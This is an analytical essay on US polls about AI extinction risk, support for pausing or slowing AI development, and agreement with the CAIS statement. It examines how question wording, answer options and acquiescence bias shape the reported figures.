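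People may also rank threats differently by concern than by probability, and the national ranking need not match any one person's. A safer version of the argument uses Rethink Priorities' two polls. In June, half of adults put the chance of extinction from AI at 15% or more, while in April only 4% had named AI as the most likely cause of extinction. If both polls were right, about 46% of adults must have thought another cause was at least as likely as AI, which would put their total chance of extinction at 30% or more. That is a gloomy view for nearly half the country to hold, but it is possible. Even this inference is loose, because the April question had no time limit, and someone could expect AI to be the main danger this century and an asteroid to be the main danger in the long run.

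The argument also assumes that the rankings are accurate and the percentages are not. If a pollster had asked for a percentage for each threat, respondents might well have given nuclear war 40% and climate change 30%. AI's rank would be unchanged, but the total would be absurdly high. Every percentage would then be inflated, and the ranking would not show by how much. Rethink Priorities suggested asking about a range of threats in future research, which would test this.

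Stein-Perlman is still probably right that 15% is too high as a description of what most people believed. The strongest reasons are that the most common answer was about 1% and that estimates fell sharply when people answered in odds. There is also some direct evidence that thinking about other threats lowers people's estimates for AI. When Public First asked those who had put the chance below 1 in 100 for their reasons, 53% chose the option that other factors, such as climate change or nuclear war, were more likely to destroy civilisation. Another 39% thought the idea sounded like science fiction, and 34% didn't believe that advanced AI could defeat humanity. A high chance of nuclear war is no reason to think AI safe, but many respondents reasoned this way. However, "must be much lower" is too strong, because people may not have had a fixed estimate.

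### Newer estimates

Newer surveys have the same problems. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports answers from the audience at a Harvard University event, who chose a range for the probability that AI would cause extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power. Before the event, the median answer was in the 40–60% range and the mean was 50.5%. AI researchers who typed in their own numbers for a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, so experts' answers were skewed too. The Harvard study lists the use of ranges as one possible cause of the difference, along with a self-selected audience, a change in the question's wording and two years of rapid progress in AI. Because no group answered the same question in another format, it is impossible to tell how much each contributed.

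The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) is more informative about the public. The magazine polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026, and 27% said AI was likely to drive humanity extinct. Nearly all of those voters left AI out of their top two issues. The headline's "could" is weaker than the "likely" they endorsed.

The 27% is well below YouGov's 44% from 2023, but the gap doesn't show that fewer people now expect extinction. One poll covered registered voters and the other adult citizens, and YouGov's figure included everyone who chose "somewhat likely". YouGov also asked how concerned people were about extinction, using nearly the same question in spring 2023 and spring 2026, and found about the same level of concern both times.

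The newer figure is closer to two others from 2023. In Rethink Priorities' April poll, 22% thought extinction at least moderately likely within fifty years, and in Public First's, 26% put the chance at 1 in 10 or more. But the share who appear to take the possibility seriously depends on the question. When Rethink Priorities asked for a percentage in June 2023, more than half of adults gave a number above 10%.

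## Questions on pausing or slowing AI development

YouGov's first question about a pause, asked on 3 April 2023, presented only one side of the argument. YouGov told respondents that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed an open letter, quoted the letter's warning, and asked whether they would support "a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development". Of the 20,810 adults surveyed, 41% strongly supported a pause, 28% somewhat supported one, 13% opposed it and 18% were not sure.

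In its second poll, from 7 to 11 April, YouGov randomly assigned each respondent one of three wordings. Among those asked only about a six-month pause, 57% supported it and 22% opposed it. A second group saw the original wording, which included the letter and its warning, and split 61% to 19%. A third group also read that critics thought the letter overstated the risks and threatened research with "enormous social and economic benefits", and split 60% to 20%. YouGov concluded that wording seemed to have "little effect here, at least for the wording tested".

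### What the experiment could detect

With 1,000 respondents split among three wordings, each group had about 333 people. If 60% of a group support a pause, the margin of error is about 5.3 points. The margin on the difference between two such groups is √2 times as large, or about 7 points.

The letter added four points to support, from 57% to 61%. Given the margin of error, its true effect could have been anything from a loss of three points to a gain of eleven, so the experiment ruled out only a very large effect. YouGov would have needed about 1,150 people per wording for a four-point gap to equal the margin of error. Its first poll had 20,810 people, and dividing them among the three wordings would have reduced the margin to under 2 points.

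The biggest gap was between two groups that read the same question. The original wording drew 69% support on 3 April and 61% a week later, while opposition rose from 13% to 19%. The margin of error on the 8-point fall in support is about 5 points, so the fall was probably not due to chance. YouGov noted that its first poll came shortly after the letter. The second poll also covered only citizens, and it asked about a pause after respondents had considered nine ways the human race might end, which may have made AI look like one danger among many. Timing and context seem to have mattered at least as much as the arguments YouGov was testing.

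All three versions also proposed the same mild pause, and only the introduction varied. The pause would last just six months, and respondents could take "some kinds" of development to mean the kinds they liked least. The question left out who would enforce the pause or pay for it. YouGov could have tested how far support extended by comparing six months with five years, or "some kinds" with "all".

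### The other pause questions of 2023

The table shows the main pause questions from 2023. The last column leaves out respondents who took no side, which makes polls with different "not sure" and neutral options easier to compare.

| Poll, 2023 | Wording | Support | Oppose | No side taken | Support among those taking a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 3 April | Letter and its warning | 69% | 13% | 18% | 84% |
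| YouGov, 7–11 April | No arguments | 57% | 22% | 21% | 72% |
| YouGov, 7–11 April | Letter and its warning | 61% | 19% | 20% | 76% |
| YouGov, 7–11 April | Letter and its critics | 60% | 20% | 20% | 75% |
| Rethink Priorities, April | Both sides, with a neutral option | 51% | 25% | 24% | 67% |
| YouGov, June | Six-month pause, some kinds of AI | 56% | 20% | 24% | 74% |
| AI Policy Institute, July | "Legally enforced pause" on advanced research | 49% | 25% | 26% | 66% |
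| YouGov, August | Six-month pause, some kinds of AI | 58% | 19% | 23% | 75% |

Rethink Priorities tried to write a more neutral question. It said that "some" technology leaders, rather than more than 1,000, had signed the letter, so that respondents would feel less pressure to give the answer the pollster seemed to want. It also described the opposing view of other technology leaders and let people choose a neutral answer, which 20% did.

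Support was nine points lower in Rethink Priorities' poll than in YouGov's balanced version, and the neutral option explains only part of the gap. In YouGov's version, 20% were not sure, while 24% in Rethink Priorities' poll were neutral or didn't know, so the neutral option seems mostly to have attracted people who would otherwise have said they were not sure. Opposition was also five points higher in Rethink Priorities' poll, which adding a neutral option cannot explain. The wording of the arguments and the different source of respondents probably account for the rest.

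The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for caution about AI, asked about "a legally enforced pause on advanced artificial intelligence research" and got the lowest support in the table. The phrase "legally enforced" may have put some people off. But the institute also left out the six-month limit and polled voters instead of all adults, so the effect of the phrase can't be isolated.

YouGov's June and August results, listed by AI Impacts, are very close to the 57% for the bare question in April. This stability is some evidence that the question measured something consistent. AI Impacts' September 2023 overview mistakenly gives strong support in August as 58%, which would bring total support to 80%. Strong support was actually 36%, and total support was 58%.

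Support for a pause was also a poor guide to fear of extinction. In Rethink Priorities' poll, the oldest group was the most supportive of a pause, although older people were less likely to expect extinction from AI. Women were more supportive than men, although they were more sceptical that AI would ever outsmart people. While 51% of adults supported a pause, only 31% expected AI to do more harm than good, so at least 20% of adults supported a pause without expecting this. People who thought extinction within fifty years was more likely did tend to support a pause, but a supporter could equally have been thinking of jobs, schools or scams.

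In YouGov's experiment, people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were at least as likely as Americans overall to support a pause. They were also more likely to oppose one, because far fewer of them were unsure.

### Slowing down, with and without a middle option

In March 2023, before the pause letter, Public First asked whether "we" should accelerate AI development, slow it down or continue at around the same pace. 33% wanted to slow down, 39% chose the same pace and 11% wanted to accelerate. In July, the AI Policy Institute offered two choices, and 72% of voters said to slow down the development and deployment of AI while 12% said to develop and deploy it more quickly. When it offered brief arguments and a choice between going "slowly and deliberately" and speeding up, 82% chose the slower option and 8% the faster one.

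If everyone in Public First's poll who wanted to keep the same pace had been forced to choose a side and had chosen to slow down, the result would have been 72% to 11%, almost exactly what the AI Policy Institute found. The match may be partly luck, because the polls were four months apart and opinion may have shifted after the pause letter. But it shows how a question with only two options could raise support for slowing down from a third to nearly three-quarters without anyone changing their mind. People who are content with the current pace have no accurate answer to such a question and may well pick the one that sounds more prudent.

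Other two-way questions from 2023 gave a wide range of results. Ipsos found that 75% thought unchecked AI development was a bigger risk than government regulation slowing it down, and 21% thought the reverse. When Data for Progress, a polling group, asked likely voters to choose between a message in favour of slowing AI and one against it, 56% chose the message in favour and 35% the one against. The case against slowing down appears to attract a substantial minority when pollsters present it as an argument and not just as a wish to go faster.

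The AI Policy Institute also asked whether it would be a good thing if AI progress "was stopped or significantly slowed", and 62% agreed. This question combines two different policies, so the 62% may include people who wanted AI slowed but not stopped. Public First asked about stopping more directly, and only 24% called "banning new research into AI" a good idea, while 48% called it a bad one. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 72% of voters wanted to slow AI down but only 49% supported a legally enforced pause on advanced research, so at least 23% wanted a slowdown without endorsing the pause. Rethink Priorities had warned in April that there might be "little mass appeal" for more extreme stances.

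For every wording of the pause question polled in 2023, supporters outnumbered opponents by roughly two to one or more. Seven of the eight results came from YouGov's panel, but Rethink Priorities found the same with a different pool of respondents and a more neutral question. The level of support is much less certain. It ranged from 49% to 69%, so a bare majority is as defensible a summary as two-thirds.

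The polls are also weak evidence that people would support a pause with real drawbacks. Supporters of an enforced pause outnumbered opponents two to one but were not a majority, and respondents considered only the drawbacks that opponents mentioned in a sentence or two. Pollsters did not ask whether people would still want a pause if it slowed the search for medicines or let China take the lead.

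### Is AI moving too fast?

Newer polls with a middle option suggest that the public has become less content with the pace of AI development. In July 2026 YouGov found that 63% of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly, 24% thought the pace about right and 2% thought it too slow. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported a similar split from a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC.

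| Poll | Slow down, or too fast | Same pace, or about right | Speed up, or too slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public First, March 2023 | 33% | 39% | 11% |
| AI Policy Institute, July 2023, without arguments | 72% | not offered | 12% |
| AI Policy Institute, July 2023, with brief arguments | 82% | not offered | 8% |
| YouGov, July 2026 | 63% | 24% | 2% |
| AP-NORC, published October 2026 | 64% | 27% | 8% |

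Public First asked what should be done, while the 2026 pollsters asked what people thought of the current pace of AI development. Someone can think AI is moving too fast and still oppose a slowdown because they fear China or doubt that anyone could enforce it. Even so, the shift from 33% to more than 60% is too large to dismiss. All three polls offered a middle option, so the shift can't be due to one of them leaving it out.

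In March 2023, 42% told Public First that AI was developing faster than they had expected. Three years later, Quinnipiac University (2026) found that a slight majority felt this way, though the comparison is rough.

The exact level still varies between polls. *Poll shows 71% of Americans think AI is progressing too quickly* (Çelebi, 2026) describes a YouGov poll for The Economist in May, two months before the one that found 63%.

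### Safety at the expense of speed

Several pollsters have included a trade-off in the question, usually slower progress. In a 2025 Gallup survey (Vigers and Lall, *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*), 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI capabilities developed more slowly, while 9% preferred to develop AI as quickly as possible with fewer rules. At the end of that year, Balara (*Voters say go slow on AI development*, 2025) reported for Fox News that eight in ten voters preferred careful development to advancing rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China.

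These questions are tougher than YouGov's in 2023 because they name something the country would give up. But slower progress is hardly a sacrifice to someone who already thinks AI is moving too fast. The Gallup survey also found that 79% thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, so at least 59% of respondents must have wanted both the rules and more advanced AI. Those wishes are compatible, but they don't show which respondents would choose if they could not have both. Gallup did not ask which rules respondents wanted to keep, so a person who wanted only a ban on selling personal data would have counted among the 80%.

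The Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a University of Maryland survey of 1,202 adults, shows how easily people agree with both sides. Respondents rated arguments for and against making companies test AI programs before using them for important decisions, such as who gets a loan. The argument that caution was better "even if it means slowing down some innovation" convinced 84%. The opposing argument, that such caution would hurt innovation, convinced 60%, so at least 44% must have found both convincing.

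After reading five arguments on each side, 79% of respondents favoured the testing requirement and 20% opposed it. This is better evidence of a considered opinion than a single question about speed, since respondents knew what the policy would do and had read the objections. But it shows support for testing, and a company whose program passed could continue at full speed.

### From a six-month pause to a ban on superintelligence

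The proposals in newer polls go much further than the one YouGov tested in 2023. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025) reports a survey of 1,509 adults about a temporary pause on AI that can outperform humans at most tasks, lasting until stronger regulations are in place. Support was 67%, opposition 16%, and 17% were not sure, almost the same as YouGov's original 69%, 13% and 18%. Like YouGov's original question, Verasight's mentioned only supporters ("some experts have proposed"), but its proposed pause had no fixed end and a clearer target.

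The Future of Life Institute, the organisation behind the pause letter, summarised a survey of 2,000 adults in *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). The pollster's slides, Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), show that respondents first read a long description of superhuman AI. The description mentioned enormous benefits, extreme risks, and many researchers' belief that superhuman AI might follow within months or even weeks once AI matched human experts. Just under two-thirds of respondents supported an immediate pause until safety was proven. 64% thought superhuman AI should never be developed or should wait until people could confirm that it was safe and controllable, and 30% chose never.

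The long introduction makes these answers better informed than those of 2023, but less typical of what people think without a briefing. Respondents could support more than one approach. Nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development, so more than a third must have supported both that and an immediate pause. Some may have wanted a pause first and slow development afterwards.

Among the people who knew least about what AI can do, an immediate pause was the second most popular approach, yet 39% also supported unrestricted development, one of the highest shares of any group. Acquiescence bias, the tendency to agree with whatever a pollster proposes, probably explains some of this.

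The institute's president, Max Tegmark, overstated the survey's findings. Fortune (2025) reported that only 5% of adults supported the status quo of unregulated development, and quoted Tegmark as saying that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". The 95% includes people who were unsure and people who would welcome superintelligence under some regulation. In Bryson Gillette's breakdown, 16% of adults were content for companies to continue developing superhuman AI under current conditions.

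In September 2026, Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reported support for a proposal by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that combines an AI pause with a ban on superintelligence. The 68% figure covers both parts, so it does not show how many voters wanted the ban. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published later that month, found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. In 2023, Public First's respondents had also leaned against a ban on new research, but only a third had wanted to slow down.

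These results are compatible if people think of superintelligence as something separate from the AI they know. They might then expect a ban on new AI research to threaten improvements in medicine and phones, but not expect a ban on superintelligence to take away anything they have. That would explain why proposals much stronger than a six-month pause get about as much support in polls. A pollster could test this with another split ballot, asking half the sample about banning "superintelligence" and the other half about banning any AI more capable than today's chatbots.

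## Agreement with the one-sentence statement on extinction

The Center for AI Safety wrote the CAIS statement for experts and public figures to sign, not as a survey question. The full statement is "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." Within two months of its publication, three pollsters had asked Americans whether they agreed with it. Rethink Priorities estimated in early June 2023 that 59% of adults agreed and 26% disagreed. In YouGov's *Views on AI* survey, conducted the same week, 55% agreed and 18% disagreed. In July, the AI Policy Institute reported that 70% of voters agreed and 11% disagreed.

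| Poll, 2023 | Respondents | Agree | Disagree | No side taken | Agreement among those taking a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities, 2–3 June | 2,407 adults | 59% | 26% | 15% | 69% |
| Rethink Priorities, "support" or "oppose" | The same people | 58% | 22% | 20% | 73% |
| YouGov, 1–5 June | 2,000 adult citizens | 55% | 18% | 27% | 75% |
| AI Policy Institute, 18–21 July | 1,001 voters | 70% | 11% | 19% | 86% |

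In all three polls, many more people agreed with the statement than disagreed, but the ratio was about two to one in Rethink Priorities' poll and more than six to one in the institute's.

### Why the same sentence drew 55% and 70%

The two June polls differ mainly in how many people took no side. Rethink Priorities had far fewer than YouGov, even though it offered a neutral answer as well as "don't know" and YouGov offered only "not sure". The statement is formal and contains words like "mitigating" and "societal-scale", so Rethink Priorities' respondents, who were practised survey-takers from Prolific, may have found it easier to judge than YouGov's panel did. In YouGov's survey, 30% of people with family incomes under $50,000 were not sure, against 13% of those with incomes of $100,000 or more. But Rethink Priorities adjusted for income and education, which should have reduced any gap between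 the polls that came from those factors.

The 15-point gap between YouGov and the AI Policy Institute is harder to explain. The margin of error on the difference between the two polls is only about 4 points, and YouGov supplied the respondents for both, so a different panel can't be the reason.

The institute polled voters, while YouGov polled all adult citizens, and this difference accounts for roughly 4 points of the 15-point gap. In YouGov's poll, 61% of those who had voted for Joe Biden in 2020 agreed with the statement, as did 56% of those who had voted for Donald Trump, or about 59% of the two groups together. A shift in opinion between June and July is unlikely to explain much of the rest, since support for a six-month pause among YouGov's respondents was 56% in June and 58% in August.

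The neighbouring questions are the most plausible explanation for the remaining 11 points, but this is only a conjecture. YouGov's respondents reached the statement after questions about jobs, schools and AI-generated pictures, several of which invited them to say something good about AI. The institute's questionnaire also asked about fear of AI, accidental catastrophe and threats to human existence. Those items come before the statement in the list that AI Impacts compiled, though people may have seen them in a different order. People who have just said that AI could cause a catastrophe will find it awkward to deny that preventing one should be a priority. YouGov's context is also partly unknown, because it did not publish 45 other questions from its questionnaire.

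### The tendency to agree

The three pollsters all gave people a sentence and asked whether they agreed with it. This invites acquiescence bias, in which some people agree out of politeness, haste or the lack of a view of their own. Two older surveys on AI Impacts' list suggest how much this can matter. In 2017, Morning Consult found that 50% of Americans agreed that AI was humanity's greatest existential threat, and 31% disagreed. A year later, the Centre for the Governance of AI asked people to assess 15 global risks, and AI ranked near the bottom. The surveys differed in sample as well as format, but it is hard to believe that half of Americans really saw AI as humanity's greatest existential threat.

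A researcher can measure the bias by reversing the statement. The political scientists Hill and Roberts did this with political claims, many of them false, and *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias* describes an attempt to replicate their work. Each respondent saw either a claim, such as "Pope Francis endorsed Donald Trump", or its denial. If people answered purely from belief, the share accepting the claim would equal the share rejecting the denial. In Hill and Roberts's survey of December 2020, the share accepting the claim was about 15 points higher on average. The gap was 42 points on one question, where 64% accepted that the FBI director had alerted Congress to new emails on Hillary Clinton's server in October 2016, but only 22% rejected the denial.

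The August 2025 replication ran the same test on two groups. The average gap was 12 points among 2,193 respondents from Lucid/Cint, the online platform Hill and Roberts had used, and 5 points among 3,036 from Bovitz–Forthright, a panel with a better record of careful answers. Much of the apparent bias therefore depended on who was answering.

Differences by education level support this reading. On Lucid/Cint, people who said they had a postgraduate degree were the most inclined to accept whatever they read, contrary to decades of research. The pattern disappeared on the Bovitz panel, where the researchers could check claims about education against the company's own records. They concluded that inattentive and dishonest respondents had produced the pattern, and that attention checks alone don't solve the problem. Pew Research Center's *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*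 (2026) also found limits to screening. In an opt-in survey from November 2024, trap questions and an automated screening service improved the data somewhat, but matching respondents to voter records did not reduce error.

The 2023 polls on the CAIS statement all used opt-in respondents, but none came from Lucid/Cint. Rethink Priorities also required people to pass two attention checks. The bias in these polls might therefore be closer to 5 points than to 15, though more people may go along with a claim about an unfamiliar technology than with one about the Pope.

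YouGov has tested the agree/disagree format in Britain with two split-ballot experiments. In one, it asked some respondents whether they agreed that the government was not doing enough to help the people of Ukraine, and 22% did. Others saw the same question with "or disagree" added, and 24% agreed. A third group chose between "too little", "too much" and "about the right amount", and only 17% chose "too little". YouGov attributed the drop of 5 to 7 points to acquiescence. Some of the drop may instead have occurred because the third question had a middle answer that attracted people who were mildly dissatisfied. But British opinion on Ukraine was fairly settled, and acquiescence should be stronger on subjects people know less about.

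The other experiment found that giving a reason for one side changed answers much more than the format alone did. YouGov asked one group whether Britain should leave the European Convention on Human Rights to gain more control over its borders, and 38% agreed. When it asked a neutral question, 20% wanted to leave. When the question instead gave a reason for staying, 21% disagreed with staying.

The CAIS statement gives no explicit reason to agree with it, but its wording is not neutral. It refers to "the risk of extinction from AI" as something that exists, and it lists AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, which nearly everyone takes seriously. A respondent who doubts that the risk exists has to reject the whole sentence, including the part about giving priority to preventing extinction.

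### Whether agree/disagree questions are worse

Survey researchers disagree about how much the agree/disagree format lowers the quality of answers. Saris, Revilla and colleagues randomly assigned people in representative samples to different question formats, and found that agree/disagree questions produced much lower-quality answers than questions whose options state the opinion directly, such as "too little" or "too much". However, *Much ado about acquiescence* (2015) found little evidence that switching to such questions improves the data.

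Even if the 2015 study is right, the headline figure that reports of the CAIS polls relied on could still be too high. Research on validity mostly tests whether people who score high on one question also score high on others where they should. If acquiescence added exactly ten points to agreement in every group, comparisons between old and young or between Democrats and Republicans would come out the same. The question would then pass most tests of validity, even though the headline figure was ten points too high.

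There is also no standard correction for acquiescence bias that can be subtracted from the poll results. An internal meta-analysis in *Acquiescence Bias and Criterion Validity* (2026) indicates that the size of the bias varies with the sample and with what is being measured.

### How much acquiescence the 59% would need

A simple model shows what acquiescence could and could not do to these results. Leave out the people who took no side. Suppose that a share *a* of the rest will agree with anything, and that the others have real views, with a share *p* of them in favour of the statement. Total agreement is then

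*a* + (1 − *a*)*p*.

If the people with real views split evenly, *p* is one half and this becomes (1 + *a*)/2. In Rethink Priorities' poll, 59 of every 85 people who took a side agreed, or 69%, which gives an *a* of about 39%. So the public could have been evenly divided on the CAIS statement only if nearly four in ten of the people who took a side would have agreed with any statement. An even split would require an *a* of 51% in YouGov's poll and 73% in the AI Policy Institute's.

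The reversal experiments give a rough idea of *a*. Only people with real views would reject a reversed statement, so the share rejecting it would be (1 − *a*)*p*. Subtracting this from the first expression leaves *a*, so the gap between the two wordings is an estimate of the share who agree with anything. The experiments found average gaps of about 5 to 15 points. The table shows the share of people with real views who would favour the statement under different values of *a*.

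| Poll | Nobody agrees with anything | 5% do | 15% do | 39% do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities | 69% | 68% | 64% | 50% |
| YouGov | 75% | 74% | 71% | 60% |
| AI Policy Institute | 86% | 86% | 84% | 78% |

If *a* is 15% and the people who agree with anything hold the same underlying views as everyone else, then 64% of the 85% who took a side in Rethink Priorities' poll would really agree. That is 54% of adults instead of 59%.

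The AI Policy Institute's later *AIPI Survey* of 1,053 people, apparently from May 2024, included the statement that it doesn't matter to the respondent whether AI generated what they are reading or watching. Only 24% agreed. People who agree with every statement would have agreed with this one too, so they made up at most 24% of the sample, or 27% of those who took a side. If the same limit applied to Rethink Priorities' respondents, at least 58% of those with real views would still have favoured the CAIS statement.

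The model is crude. Real people don't divide into those who agree with everything and those who never do, and someone with strong feelings about AI-generated articles may still agree with a sentence about extinction without much thought. Some respondents tend to reject whatever they are shown. The model also ignores people who were not sure, although discouraging that answer probably leads some of them to agree. Most importantly, one percentage cannot determine two unknowns, so any value of *a* from 0 to 69% fits Rethink Priorities' figure if *p* changes to match.

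To separate them, a pollster would have to give half the sample a reversed statement, such as "Reducing the risk of extinction from AI should not be a global priority." None of the three pollsters did this, and AI Impacts' list of surveys includes no such test by anyone else.

Rethink Priorities asked everyone both whether they agreed with the statement and whether they supported it, and varied which question came first. It also randomly varied whether the answers ran from agreement to disagreement or the reverse, which prevents distortions from people's habit of picking options near the top of a list. But the statement's wording never changed, so a person who wanted to go along with it could choose "agree" wherever that option appeared, and "support" for the same reason. The similarity of the two totals, 59% and 58%, is weak reassurance because the same people gave both answers.

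### Agreement without a price

A bigger problem with these polls than acquiescence is probably that people can sincerely agree with the CAIS statement without committing to much, because it mentions no policy, budget or sacrifice. Rethink Priorities warned that agreement in its own poll may not carry over to support for specific measures. It added that someone may also reject the comparison with nuclear war and still favour regulation.

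*The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the AI Policy Institute's survey of 1,007 likely voters, shows how agreement can shrink when people have an alternative. In it, 82% agreed with the statement that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they could demonstrate control over it. When the same voters chose between mandatory safety standards and a ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proved them safe, 66% chose the standards and only 21% chose the ban. The ban was broader than the statement because it also covered systems more powerful than today's but not smarter than humans, so some respondents had good reason to accept only the statement. However, the statement also offered no alternative to the restriction it proposed.

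In that survey, the three agree/disagree items drew 82% to 86% agreement, while the federal oversight questions that asked whether people supported or opposed a single proposal drew 59% to 71% support. The topics also differed, so the whole gap can't be attributed to the question format. The institute recruited these voters through Cint, the platform on which the replication of Hill and Roberts's work had found the larger bias.

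However, agree/disagree questions do not always give the higher figure. In the institute's earlier *AIPI Survey*, 50% agreed that it would be a good thing if AI progress "was stopped or significantly slowed", but 83% said progress should be slower when the only other choice was faster. The milder proposal and the lack of a "not sure" option had a larger effect than any tendency to agree.

The ages of the people who agreed are a better sign that the CAIS question measured something other than fear. In YouGov's June survey, 58% of people aged 65 and over agreed with the statement, compared with 49% of those under 30. Yet in YouGov's second April poll, the older group was half as likely as the younger one to be concerned about AI ending humanity. Rethink Priorities also found the most disagreement among 18- to 24-year-olds. Acquiescence bias is unlikely to explain this, since Hill and Roberts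 found it stronger among younger people. More plausibly, older people agreed with the statement because they read it as a call for caution about a technology they distrusted.

### Why people disagreed

Later in 2023, Rethink Priorities put the statement to a new sample and asked people to explain their answers in their own words. In this sample, 31.2% disagreed, a little more than the 26% Rethink Priorities had estimated for the whole population. It then sorted the explanations of those who disagreed into themes, and some explanations fell under more than one.

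| Theme | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not yet a threat | 21.6% |
| Humans will keep control of AI | 8.8% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable of such harm | 5.0% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% |
| AI has no physical body | 0.6% |

The last row represents two people, so the analysis must have covered about 310 to 360 people who disagreed. That is enough to rank the larger themes but too few to tell us much about the small ones.

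Most people who disagreed with the statement did not deny that AI could be dangerous. Many objected to its comparison of AI with pandemics and nuclear war; one wrote, "It's not nuclear war bad". Others named climate change, which the statement does not mention. Among those who disagreed, 43.3% of younger people said that other priorities mattered more, against 27.8% of older people. This may help explain how young adults could be the most worried about extinction and the least inclined to agree with the statement. They may have worried about several things and not counted AI among the worst.

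The respondents who said AI was not yet a threat treated the weakness of the AI systems of the time as reason enough not to prioritize the risk. One complained that Siri could not reliably take down text messages. Rethink Priorities noted that this argument needs further steps, such as the belief that there will be time to respond later, which respondents may have held without writing them down. AI systems have improved greatly since then, so this group's answers were the most likely to change.

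Part of the trouble is that the word "alongside" is ambiguous. Rethink Priorities suggested that some people take it to mean that AI is as important as pandemics and nuclear war, others that it belongs in the same general class, and others only that it should be one of many risks that governments attend to. Someone who thought AI deserved a hundredth of the effort spent on preventing nuclear war could agree with the statement under the weakest reading and disagree under the strongest.

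Rethink Priorities did not formally analyse the comments of people who agreed. It said they were less informative because many simply repeated that AI was a risk. Its example was "It has a lot of risk potential, so it should be taken seriously", which does not mention extinction. There is therefore better evidence about why a quarter of Americans rejected the statement than about what the majority had in mind when they accepted it.

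### The Reuters/Ipsos 61%

In May 2023, two weeks before the CAIS statement appeared, Reuters and the pollster Ipsos reported another such majority. They had asked 4,415 adults whether they agreed that the uncontrollable effects of AI could be so harmful as to risk humankind's future. Of these, 61% agreed, 22% disagreed and 17% were unsure. The Reuters headline, *AI threatens humanity's future, say 61% of Americans* (2023), drops the word "could". In Fortune, Meyer's *Most Americans see A.I. as an existential threat* (2023) went further and called most Americans "pretty terrified".

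The question had the same weaknesses as the CAIS statement. It took for granted that AI's effects would be uncontrollable, and it asked people to agree only that something could happen. Among those who took a side, 73% agreed. If the public were evenly divided, about 47% of those who took a side would have to be people who agree with any statement, which is far more than the experiments suggest is typical. Most of the people who agreed therefore probably did think AI might be dangerous on that scale, but their agreement doesn't show that they were terrified. Meyer reported that 32% of evangelical Christians and 24% of other people strongly agreed, so the national figure for strong agreement was between 24% and 32%. At least 29 of the 61 percentage points of agreement therefore came from people who agreed less than strongly.

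Two-sided questions from the same period gave answers on either side of 61%. According to AI Impacts, a Quinnipiac telephone poll a week later found that 54% thought AI posed a danger to humanity and 31% thought it would benefit humanity. In a July Harvard CAPS/Harris poll of registered voters, 74% chose "AI can be dangerous" over the view that the fears were overblown. The Harris statement was easier to agree with because almost anything can be dangerous. The strength of the claim mattered at least as much as whether the question offered an alternative.

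The partisan gap also changed with the wording. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 70% of Trump voters saw AI as a threat to humanity, against 60% of Biden voters. When YouGov asked about the CAIS statement a few weeks later, 61% of Biden voters agreed, against 56% of Trump voters. The second gap is close to what chance could produce, but the ten-point lead among Trump voters had disappeared. If voters had settled beliefs about extinction, the gap should not have shifted like this. Trump voters may have responded to the image of a technology out of control, and Biden voters to the call for a "global priority" alongside pandemics, a cause associated with their side by 2023.

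## The AI Policy Institute's July 2023 poll and its press release

The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) had a much larger stake in whether Americans feared AI than YouGov or Pew, which poll on hundreds of subjects. In the August 2023 press release that launched it, AIPI wrote that the field lacked an organisation to "both gauge and shape public opinion" and that it would fill that role. It described its core mission as demonstrating that the public had valid concerns about AI and wanted regulation, which would have been harder if its first poll had found voters unworried. It also planned to "pressure lawmakers to take action" and to concentrate on catastrophe and extinction at a time when much of the public discussion was about jobs.

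A sponsor with a stake in the results can publish accurate numbers, but its summary needs checking against the toplines. AI Impacts, which labels the AI Policy Institute (AIPI) a "pro-caution advocacy organization", listed the results question by question, so most of the release's claims can be checked. By November 2026, AIPI's home page described its work as "independent research and polling" and no longer mentioned shaping opinion, though the figures there still came from July 2023.

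### What YouGov contributed

YouGov interviewed 1,001 voters online from 18 to 21 July. According to EMARKETER's *Are US Voters Excited or Concerned About the Growth of AI?* (2023), YouGov weighted the sample by gender, age, race, education and region, using census surveys, voter registration lists and the 2020 presidential vote.

Weighting does not affect how questions are worded or ordered, which answers are offered, or which results go into a press release. The client usually makes the final decisions on these, and the institute seems to have chosen the wording here. Several of the statements reappeared word for word in its later *AIPI Survey*, which it ran on web panels without crediting YouGov. In July 2023, 55% agreed with "I feel afraid of artificial intelligence", compared with 53% in the later survey.

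A poll that uses respondents supplied by YouGov can get a very different result from YouGov's own questions. In April, YouGov found that 46% of adults were concerned about AI ending the human race. In July, the institute reported 76% for a similar question put to voters YouGov had supplied.

YouGov's part still mattered, because the sample was one of the better things about the 2023 poll and the institute's later samples were weaker. The July 2023 margin of error, 3.3 points, is what a random sample of about 880 people would have. The institute reported a margin of 5.2 points for 1,000 Californians in July 2024, equivalent to a random sample of only about 355. AIPI's *AI Toplines* (2026) gives a margin of 4.2 points for a June survey of 1,007 likely voters, equivalent to about 540.

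### The 86% and the 76%

The institute said in the release that 86% of voters believed AI could accidentally cause a catastrophic event. That total combines the 28% who called such an event extremely likely, the 25% who said very likely and the 33% who said somewhat likely. The only other point on the scale was "not at all likely", which 7% chose, and the remaining 7% were presumably unsure.

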